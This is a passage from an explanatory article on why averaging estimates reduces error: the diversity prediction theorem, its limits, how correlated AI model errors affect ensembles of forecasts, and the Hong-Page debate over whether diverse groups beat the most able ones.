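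Plausible causes of correlated errors include shared training data and training on other models' outputs, which could pass errors from one developer's model to another's. Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons for similar answers, but note that developers keep the details of training private. Kuai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which models trained on another model's outputs kept recognisable traces of that model. These traces are not necessarily shared errors, and none of the error studies varied the training data or the source model to see whether errors changed.

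Shared benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, could make models' answers more alike in two ways. If the questions and answers leak into several models' training data, those models will tend to answer the questions correctly, which increases raw agreement but produces matching errors only where the leaked answers are wrong. If developers improve their models against the same tests, they may all neglect the same untested weaknesses. None of these studies tests either possibility.

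Separating the causes would take a controlled experiment, such as training several models from scratch and varying only how much their data overlaps, or whether they learn from the same model's outputs. Kuai and colleagues say their audit doesn't establish causes, and they recommend controlled studies of training history as a next step.

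## The diversity prediction theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about votes, which are either right or wrong. Numerical estimates can be wrong by different amounts and in opposite directions, and averaging the estimates partly cancels opposite errors. The diversity prediction theorem gives the exact amount by which averaging reduces error, measured as squared distance from the truth.

Suppose n members of a group estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their estimates s₁ to sₙ and the mean estimate c. Then

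(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The left-hand side is the squared error of the mean estimate. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is prediction diversity, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

To prove this, split each member's error into two parts, sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), and square it:

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ).

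When we average over the members, the last term vanishes because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The average squared error therefore equals the prediction diversity plus the squared error of the mean, and rearranging gives the theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, derives it from Pythagoras' theorem, with the average squared error as the square of the longest side.

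Here are two groups that estimate a quantity whose true value is 10:

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Prediction diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 2, 12, 19 | 11 | 49.67 | 48.67 | 1 |

The second group is more than three times as diverse as the first, but its mean is no closer to the truth, because its average squared error is higher by the same amount.

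The formula dates back at least to 1994, when Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Their version also covers weighted averages, provided the weights are positive and add up to one. They called the diversity term "ambiguity". Scott Page gave the theorem its present name in his 2007 book *The Difference*.

### What the identity guarantees

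Prediction diversity is never negative, so the squared error of the mean prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error. It is smaller whenever any two members disagree.

The mean can still be less accurate than the best member's estimate. If the truth is 10 and the estimates are 10, 12 and 17, the mean is 13, although one member is exactly right. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) points out that one usually can't tell in advance which member will be best on a given question. The mean is a better choice than a member picked at random, but someone with good evidence about who is best may do better by following that member.

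The theorem holds whether or not the members are competent or independent. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with experts who step on a scale and whose weights in pounds are used as estimates of the price of oil. The squared error of the mean weight is still no larger than the average squared error of the individual weights. The theorem limits the group's error only relative to its members' errors, so the mean of bad estimates can be very bad.

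Since the squared error of the mean can't be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as prediction diversity. We can calculate diversity without knowing the truth, so wide disagreement proves that the members are inaccurate on average. Close agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they may all make similar errors.

Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They trained five networks on a simple function, and at each step they added to the training set whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. These networks ended up with a lower error than networks trained on random examples.

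### Does adding diversity help?

Romaniega argues that the formula does not imply that increasing diversity will reduce the group's error, because average error and diversity both depend on the same estimates, so a change that raises one will usually change the other. In his example with two estimates, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the squared error of the mean also rises, from about 0.0025 to 0.1056.

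He also criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd can be both diverse and badly wrong. If the true value is 10 and the estimates are 12, 22 and 32, diversity is 66.67, which is higher than in either group in the table. The squared error of the mean is still 144.

Romaniega concludes that accuracy and diversity play unequal roles. A low average squared error guarantees that the squared error of the mean is also low, but high diversity does not. Because the average squared error can't be lower than diversity, a large enough increase in diversity must also raise the average squared error.

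The objection to the recipe is sound, but the formula is still useful for comparing groups whose members are equally accurate. Suppose the group with estimates 6, 12 and 15 can add a fourth member, whose estimate is either 4 or 16. Either estimate would be off by 6 and would raise the average squared error from 15 to 20.25. With 4, diversity rises to 19.69 and the squared error of the mean falls from 1 to 0.56. With 16, diversity rises only to 15.19 and the squared error of the mean rises to 5.06. The estimate of 4 helps, even though it is less accurate than any of the original three, because the group's mean was too high. Adding a member lowers the group's error only if diversity rises by more than the average error does.

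Page himself has made much the same point. A review in Econlib (2008) noted that *The Difference* makes individual competence a key condition for the benefits of diversity. Romaniega quotes a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, in which Page warns against picking the most diverse group and recommends looking for the one whose diversity is closest to its average error. By the identity, this is the group with the smallest collective error, so one can only find it using questions with known answers and hope it does as well on new ones.

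Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make five networks disagree more by holding back different training examples from each. This increased disagreement but left each network with less to learn from. When they held back 40 of the 200 examples from each network, the group's error was about the same as when they held back none. In other set-ups the error was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and they couldn't say when the method would help.

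### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity describes estimates that a group has already made. Predicting how well a group of models will do requires accounting for chance, because a model's estimate may depend on which training data it received or on randomness in its output. A model's bias is the difference between its expected estimate and the truth, and its variance measures how much its estimate varies around that expected value. The covariance of two models is positive if their estimates tend to be above or below their expected values together.

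Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed a group's expected error in these terms. If B is the average bias of n models, V their average variance and C the average covariance over all pairs, then, for a fixed true value,

expected squared error of the mean = B² + V/n + (1 − 1/n)C.

The expected squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. The mean has bias B and variance V/n + (1 − 1/n)C. The variance formula comes from the same calculation as the effective number of votes.

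The table shows the expected squared error of the mean when the models have a bias of 1 and a variance of 9:

| Average covariance | 1 model | 3 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4.6 | 4 |

Adding models shrinks the V/n term toward zero but does not remove the average bias or the covariance. Repeated samples from one AI model on a fixed question have zero covariance but the same bias, so their mean converges to the model's expected answer, which may be wrong.

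The decomposition also explains why diversity helps in some cases and not in others. If all the models have the same bias, expected diversity is (1 − 1/n)(V − C). For three models with a variance of 9 and a covariance of 3, this is 4. There are two ways to raise it to 6:

- Reducing the covariance to 0 leaves each model's expected error at 10 and lowers the group's from 6 to 4.
- Increasing the variance to 12 raises each model's expected error to 13 and the group's from 6 to 7.

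Brown and colleagues explain that variance contributes both to diversity and to the members' own errors, so one can't maximise diversity in isolation. Page's lecture slides include the same decomposition and the diversity prediction theorem.

Models with different biases can also cancel one another's errors. If one model tends to be 2 too high and another 2 too low, their average has no bias. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show that averaging models of the same kind does not reduce bias in this way. They predicted Californian house prices with regression trees, models that reach a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. The average of 30 trees had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which bias made up about 0.28, so adding more trees of the same kind could hardly have reduced the error.

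### Other measures of error

The identity depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the truth is 10 and compare two pairs of estimates, 8 and 12, and 12 and 16. Both pairs have a prediction diversity of 4. The table shows how much lower the error of the mean is than the average individual error:

| Measure of error | Gain for 8 and 12 | Gain for 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 4 | 4 |
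| Distance | 2 | 0 |
| Square root of distance | 1.41 | −0.07 |

When error is measured as squared distance from the truth, the gain from averaging equals the diversity of the estimates, wherever the truth lies. With plain distance, averaging reduces error only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. With the square root of distance, the averaged estimate can have a larger error than the individual estimates have on average.

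*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the mean beats the average member under any strictly convex measure, which roughly means that each additional unit of error adds more to the penalty than the last. With a square-root penalty, each additional unit adds less. In the LessWrong post's example, a professor tells students that all their answers missed in the same direction and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of their miss. A student would then do better on average by adopting a random classmate's answer than by adopting the class mean. It would still be wise for the students to discuss the problem, so the benefit of discussion can't come from the identity.

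Wood and colleagues found versions of the identity for a large family of error measures, including cross-entropy, which penalises a probability forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Each measure has its own definition of diversity and its own way of combining estimates. For cross-entropy, one has to average the forecasts' log odds instead of their probabilities.

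Suppose two forecasts give the same event probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. Averaging their log odds gives about 0.897, and this combined forecast's penalty is 0.085 lower than the average penalty of the two, whether or not the event happens. The ordinary mean, 0.835, also has a lower penalty than that average, but the reduction is 0.013 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so it can't be calculated from the forecasts' disagreement alone.

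A more diverse group can still be less accurate under these other measures. Wood and colleagues compared a group of small neural networks with a group of large ones at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the large ones were so much better individually that their group had lower cross-entropy.

### Why the identity fails for majority votes

A vote is either right or wrong, so its error is 0 or 1. Wood and colleagues describe a result by Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva for questions with two options. Let disagreement be the share of voters who oppose the majority. Then

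- if the majority is right, its error is the average individual error minus disagreement;
- if the majority is wrong, its error is the average individual error plus disagreement.

Suppose five models split three to two. If the three are right, the average error is 0.4, disagreement is 0.4 and the majority's error is 0. If the three are wrong, the average error is 0.6, disagreement is still 0.4 and the majority's error is 1. Brown and Kuncheva call the disagreement good diversity in the first case and bad diversity in the second.

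Changing the voting rule doesn't help. Wood and colleagues prove that, under any rule, the difference between the average individual error and the group's error depends on the correct answer. In the three-to-two split, if a rule sided with the two, the group's error would be 0.6 below the average individual error if they were right and 0.6 above it if they were wrong.

Over many questions, the effect of disagreement depends on how often the majority is right when voters disagree. The earlier example of three models that each judge two of ten functions wrongly shows both effects:

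| Pattern of errors | Average individual error | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No overlap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors shared in pairs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, good diversity outweighs bad. Correlated errors can reverse this, as in the last row.

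The identity applies again if the models give probabilities and someone averages them, with the truth scored as 1 or 0. In the earlier example, three models gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40 that a function was vulnerable. Their prediction diversity is about 0.05, so the squared error of their mean is that much lower than their average squared error, whether or not the function is vulnerable.

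## Averaging forecasts from AI models

A probability forecast estimates an outcome that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the event happens, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.49. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over a set of questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

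The diversity prediction theorem applies to the mean forecast because the Brier score uses squared errors, but there are other ways to combine forecasts, such as taking the median. If three models give probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the mean is about 0.73 and the median is 0.70.

- The mean is 0.73.
- The median is 0.70, and would stay there if the highest forecast were 0.99.
- The mean of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), corresponds to a probability of 0.76.

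Extremising means pushing a combined forecast away from one half, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 2, a combined forecast of 0.76 becomes 0.91.

### When extremising helps

Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance on the facts everyone knows, and each of three forecasters has one more piece of evidence, which raises the probability to 70 per cent. All three forecast 0.70. If their evidence is separate, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the three pieces together give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. The mean of 0.70 is too cautious because no forecaster has seen all the evidence. If all three read the same report, however, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 0.70 is right.

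| Combined forecast | Expected Brier score, separate evidence | Expected Brier score, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (mean) | 0.119 | 0.210 |
| 0.93 (extremised) | 0.068 | 0.262 |

Extremising forecasts that rest on the same evidence does worse here than always answering 50 per cent.

Pushing the average forecast away from one half can be the wrong correction even when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 per cent, and each of three forecasters has separate evidence that alone raises the probability to 30 per cent. Counting the base rate once and each piece of evidence once gives 86 per cent, whereas multiplying the log odds of 0.30 by three gives 7 per cent.

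AI models are usually closer to the case of shared evidence, since they learn from much of the same text and may read the same search results. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting them search. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the mean forecast scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the log-odds mean did worse than both. A constant answer of 50 per cent would have done better than all three, so these forecasts needed to be moved closer to 50 per cent.

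Douven also trained two programs on 160 older questions to combine the 15 forecasts. A logistic regression scored 0.241 and a small neural network 0.264, both better than any single model. He attributes the gain to differences in the models' errors, because the regression gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others'. But much of the gain may come from avoiding extreme probabilities. A simple formula based on the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and it can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73.

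Learning the correction from past questions is safer than always extremising. Platt scaling replaces a forecast's log odds, L, with a + bL, where a corrects a general lean towards yes or no. The forecast is extremised if b is above 1 and moderated if b is below 1. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of AI systems by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

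### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of averaging alongside a Metaculus tournament between October 2023 and January 2024. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, they asked twelve models the same 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, and took the median of all the answers to each question. They compared it with the median human forecast from the tournament, which had 925 participants. The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20, and the human median had 0.19.

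The difference was not statistically significant, but with 31 questions, only a difference of about 0.08 or more would have been. A further test found the two crowds equivalent within a margin of 0.081, which is wider than the 0.06 gap between the human crowd and a constant answer of 50 per cent. The study could therefore rule out a large difference between the crowds, but not a smaller one that would still matter to someone choosing between them.

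The median forecast beat the twelve models' average individual score of 0.23. But GPT-4 scored 0.15, and two other models also beat the median forecast. Someone who had picked GPT-4 in advance would have done better than the crowd, although the study had too few questions to show that GPT-4 was really the best model.

The models' forecasts were also too high on average, at 57 per cent, when 14 of the 31 events (45 per cent) happened. A gap of that size could be due to chance with so few questions, but Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found the same bias on 568 Metaculus questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging the three models' forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points, because they all err in the same direction.

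### How similar are the models' forecasts?

Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors (forecast minus outcome). He concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". At that correlation, averaging helps little, because if the models have equal error variance, the mean of their forecasts still has about 85 per cent of the error variance of one model.

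A high correlation between two models' errors is weaker evidence of shared faults than it may seem, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random, independently of each other and of the event, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the event happens half the time, their errors still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a British forecasting company, avoided this problem in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) by comparing forecasts with one another. They gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained further on forecasting questions differed more from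 Gemini.

They then scored the plain mean of every possible mix of five forecasts, with at most three from any model. Always forecasting 50 per cent would score 0 and perfect foresight would score 100. The best mix had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The best mix without Grok scored 1.7 points lower, although Grok was only third best on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

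These gains are small compared with the gain from better training. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Mantic's extra training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 on the same scale and tournament questions. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini added at most 0.6 points to the better of the two. Aitchison and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage may shrink on new questions.

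### What averaging adds to live systems

*FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports on 39 developers who entered a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in autumn 2025. Of the 29 prize winners, 86 per cent combined several forecasts. This shows that averaging is common among successful systems, but not how much it contributes to their success, because developers in live tournaments usually change several things at once.

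*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best five systems beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month. Metaculus's plain systems already combine five forecasts and have access to news, so repeated sampling alone probably doesn't explain the lead. In a live test of a system called AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score, where lower is better, 3.6 times as high. Asking one model to answer as several different personalities brought little or no improvement in two small, informal tests.

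Metaculus also compares the best AI systems with a team of its top human forecasters, the Pros. The Pros led in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been due to chance. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median forecast of each side, according to Wilson and Bash, so the comparison is between two crowds. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten Pros were again ahead of the ten best of 173 AI systems, on 99 questions in early 2026.

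### Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters?

Results are more favourable to AI on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. The institute does not report how that system would score with only one model, or with a plain average of the forecasts instead of the final model's answer.

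The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

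On 5 September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the best systems combine models from different companies and have them research parts of a question and debate the answer. Some systems also use paywalled data, or rerun past questions to improve their instructions. The article doesn't separate the effect of combining models from the effects of the other methods.

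Cup rankings also reward answering many questions. In the summer 2025 Cup, a plain Metaculus system came 37th of 551 entrants, but also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. A developer could isolate the gain from averaging by entering the combined forecast and each of its component forecasts on the same live questions. The published accounts of Cassi's system and the September Cup don't include such a comparison.

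### Adding human forecasts to AI forecasts

Human forecasters may hold evidence that models lack, so combining the two could help more than adding another model. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. Simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better:

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Average with the human median |
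|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The human forecasts made the models more accurate, but the study gives no score for the human median alone at that stage, so it can't show whether the humans gained anything from the models. The human score of 0.19 from the first study can't be used instead, because those forecasts were made earlier, when people knew less.

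ForecastBench offers a partial test, because half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and most systems are given the human crowd's forecast, or the market price, from ten days earlier. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this forecast would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the human forecast and 68.1 with it, a large improvement but still slightly below the score for copying it.

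More elaborate systems may do better. Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than the copied price, but Cassi's system scored 76.6. Dominus also ran a harder test, comparing 527 entries with the newer price on the day forecasts were due. He found that 442 were clearly worse, and none was clearly better after he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, similarly finds that leading models add almost no information to a market price, while superforecasters add more.

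Neither result shows whether averaging a forecast with the market price would help, since a forecast that is less accurate than the price can still improve on it when the two are averaged, if their errors differ. Douven had the data to test this, but he scored his models' mean forecast and the market price separately and did not report a score for their average. On 208 questions, the mean of his 15 models scored 0.266, against 0.132 for the market price in August 2025, when the newest model's training data ended.

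### When the answers leak

Researchers often test forecasting on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. A model may then have learned the outcome in training. In Douven's data, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their training data ended. On all 208 questions, the mean forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36 per cent higher (worse) than the mean forecast of ten larger models. On the 94 questions whose answers no model could have seen in training, the gap was 9 per cent.

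Leakage can also distort the choice of models for an average. A model that has memorized outcomes appears skilled, with errors that differ from those of the other models, so it gets a large weight that its accuracy on new questions won't justify. Douven trained his two combining programs on questions affected by leakage but tested them on questions without it.

Search results can also reveal the answer, for instance when a search engine misdates an article. *AI forecasting in 2026* suggests that this may have helped a 2024 system that narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 old questions and did less well on a different set. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results when they tested it on old questions. Aitchison and colleagues used only models whose training data ended before the tournament began, but they allowed sources from any time before a question's resolution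 date, and news from the last few days can make the outcome almost certain.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough to prevent leakage. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to pretend ignorance still had Brier scores that differed by 52 per cent from those of models that really didn't know. The review also lists *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* among the studies with leakage problems, but the models in that study answered within 48 hours of each question opening, before anyone knew the outcome.

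## Does diversity beat ability?

A team can also solve a hard problem by taking turns to improve a solution, rather than by voting or averaging. Whoever assembles the team has to decide whether to pick the ablest people or the most varied. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 people at random. The paper gives conditions under which the random team does better, and sums up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

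### A search around a ring

Their main evidence was a computer experiment on a ring of 2,000 points, each with an independent random value between 0 and 100. An agent is an ordered list of three different step sizes, each from 1 to 12. It checks the point that lies its first step size ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same from its current position with its second step size, then its third, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads to a higher value.

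An agent's score is the average value of the points where it stops, over all possible starting points. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such agents, and their scores are close together. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

A group searches in turn. The first agent goes as far as it can, the second starts from there, and so on. After the last agent has tried, the first tries again. The search ends only at a point where every member is stuck. Hong and Page compared groups of the best agents with groups chosen at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials:

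| Group size | Largest step size | Score of best agents | Score of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won even though their members were individually worse. In the run with the scores above, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 on their own, and the ten random agents averaged 85.6.

This happens because a group gets stuck at a point only if no member has a step that leads higher, so the number of different step sizes in the group matters more than any one agent's score. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the experiment with step sizes up to 20 and listed the members of two groups. Her ten best agents had only 10 different step sizes between them, while her ten random agents had 19. Three of the best agents used the same step sizes, 6, 10 and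 17, in different orders.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. A point that beats m others with independent random values has an average value of 100(m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 91.7 for 10 others and 95.2 for 19. Hong and Page's scores for groups of this kind, 93.5 and 96.1, are somewhat higher because a search is more likely to end at a high point than at a low one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

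Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the experiment. It has these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible solutions. A function V gives each a value from 0 to 1, all agents use the same V, and exactly one solution, x\*, has the value 1.
- An agent φ that starts at x stops at φ(x). It never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and a second attempt changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
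- Difficulty: for every agent, there is a starting point from which it fails to reach x\*.
- Diversity: for every solution x other than x\*, there is an agent with φ(x) ≠ x.
- Uniqueness: one agent has a higher average score than any other. All agents face the same distribution of starting points, and every point has some chance of being the start.
- A group can get stuck only where all its members are stuck.
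- Whoever forms the groups draws agents independently from a fixed set of types. Each type has a positive probability, and the same type can come up any number of times.

The theorem is that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N > N₁, such that a group of N₁ agents drawn at random performs better than a group of the N₁ best agents from a separate random draw of N.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets all the assumptions. There are four solutions and three types of agent:

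| Start | Value | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Agent 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starts are equally likely, Agent 1 averages 0.75 and the other two about 0.69 each. Agents 1 and 2 together always reach d. Agent 3 does as well alone as Agent 2, but adding it to Agent 1 doesn't help, because Agents 1 and 3 both get stuck at b.

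The proof has two parts. The first shows that a large random group almost always finds x\*. Let m be the probability of the rarest type. At any wrong solution, at least one type can move on, so the probability that a randomly drawn agent is stuck there is at most 1 − m. The probability that n such agents are all stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In the example, if each type has a probability of one third, there is at most about a 5 per cent chance that ten random agents would all be stuck at the same wrong solution.

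The second part is about the best agents. Each agent in the pool has the same fixed probability of being the top type, so a large enough pool contains as many copies of that type as needed. If N₁ is 10 and the pool has 60 agents, about 20 of them are copies of Agent 1, and the ten best agents are almost certainly all copies of Agent 1. Ten copies do no better than one, because a second attempt by the same type changes nothing. By the difficulty assumption, a single agent sometimes fails. The group of the best averages 0.75, while the random group averages close to 1.

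Hong and Page acknowledge that the best agents turn out identical only because the set of solutions is finite. In their more general version, the best agents become similar but not necessarily identical. They also point out that the random group must be large, and that the group of the best agents must be small enough, relative to the pool, for its members to be alike.

### Thompson's objections

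Thompson found a gap in the theorem as published. The diversity assumption requires only that when one agent gets stuck, another moves (φ(x) ≠ x), possibly to a solution of equal value. Hong and Page explain it as saying that the other agent can find an improvement. In Thompson's counterexample, solutions b and c have the same value. One agent moves from b to c and another moves from c back to b, but none gets from either to the best solution, d. These agents meet every published assumption, yet no group of them does better than the best one alone. The gap is easy to close, either by assuming that no two solutions have the same value or by requiring an actual improvement in the diversity assumption.

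Her more serious objection is that the repaired theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. By assumption, the best agent sometimes fails and copies of it add nothing. Also by assumption, someone can always improve on a wrong solution, so all the types together always succeed. It follows immediately that all the types together beat any number of copies of the best agent.

She illustrates the role of probability with a die whose faces stand for six types of agent, with Agent 1 the best. Fifty throws, representing a random group, will almost certainly include all six types. Ten thousand throws will include Agent 1 well over fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of Agent 1. Six different agents, including the best one, unsurprisingly outperform the best one alone.

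In *The Difference*, Page advises keeping the theorem in mind when choosing two hundred employees from thousands of smart applicants. Thompson replies that to apply it, an employer would have to be able to clone the applicants and be willing to hire from among the clones.

She also argued that the theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because the experiment breaks the diversity assumption. An agent with steps of up to 20 can leave the second-highest point on the ring only if the highest point is one of the next 20. On a ring of 2,000 points that happens about 1 per cent of the time, so there is nearly always a wrong solution at which every possible agent is stuck.

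Finally, Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two agents by how many positions in their lists differed. If this kind of diversity were the cause, groups with the highest possible score for it should do best. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and every one performed worse than the median of 200 random groups. She added that one could just as well call the measure "hostility" and conclude that teams should consist of people who dislike one another.

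### Was it diversity or randomness?

Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) published replies to Thompson. Singer defended diversity as the explanation and argued that the dispute depends on how one measures it. Counting step sizes supports him. Hong and Page's diversity rating treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although the two agents can take the same steps. The ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on, round to (10, 1, 2), have the highest possible rating but only ten different step sizes among them. Ten random agents with step sizes up to 20 have about 16 on average. Thompson doesn't list her highest-rated groups, so it is unclear whether they did badly because they had too few different step sizes.

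Seven agents are enough to cover all 20 step sizes, and a group chosen to cover them gets stuck only where every possible agent is stuck. So the group doesn't have to be random either. Choosing at random is an easy way to get a good spread of step sizes when nobody knows which ones the group lacks.

Another problem is that an agent with high "ability" on one ring of random values may not do well on the next. Each value is independent of its neighbours, so a high score is partly a lucky fit to one set of numbers. Grim and colleagues (2019) ran the model on smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values and an agent that is good on one landscape tends to be good on another. There, groups of the best agents could beat random groups. This case is closer to hiring than the original ring is, because an employer who tests applicants presumably hopes that their skill will carry over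 to new problems.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports replications of the ring model and a related model that uses strings of binary digits. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but neither model gives reliable evidence of when it does.

### The role of the clones

Page also replied to Thompson. In an analysis offered as a rebuttal, Romaniega argues that Page's statements of the theorem leave out several assumptions it needs. One is that there is a single best agent. Hong and Page wrote that this follows if all starting points are equally likely and no two solutions have the same value, but Romaniega found a counterexample. Suppose four solutions, a, b, c and d, have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent gets from c to d but is stuck at a and b. Another gets from a and b to c, but no further. Each averages 0.625 across the four starting points,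 and together they always reach d. If these two tie for best, a large group of the best agents contains copies of both, and no random group can beat it.

He mainly criticizes how the theorem treats clones. Under the theorem, a million Einsteins do no better than one, because each gets stuck where the last one did. Real colleagues of equal ability could divide the work or pick up where another left off. If copies can help one another like this, the proof fails. It also fails if the group of the best agents cannot include copies. In his three-agent example, the best two different agents could be Agents 1 and 2, and that pair solves everything.

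Romaniega adds that if the random group is large enough for the proof, it almost certainly contains the best agent too, so the theorem doesn't compare diversity with ability. He also mistakenly claims that in his example a group without Agent 1 could not outperform it. Agents 2 and 3 together get from a and b to c, and average 0.81 against Agent 1's 0.75. Two weaker agents can therefore beat the best one if each can move on from where the other gets stuck.

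The claim is right that a weaker member who can make progress where the others are stuck adds more to a team than a stronger one who gets stuck in the same places. The advice to pick capable people at random instead of the best has much less support. In the ring experiment, random selection worked when the random agents were only about 1.5 points worse on average, the best agents were near-duplicates, and ability was partly luck. Hong and Page themselves wrote that an ideal group would be both able and diverse.

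### When the best agents really are copies

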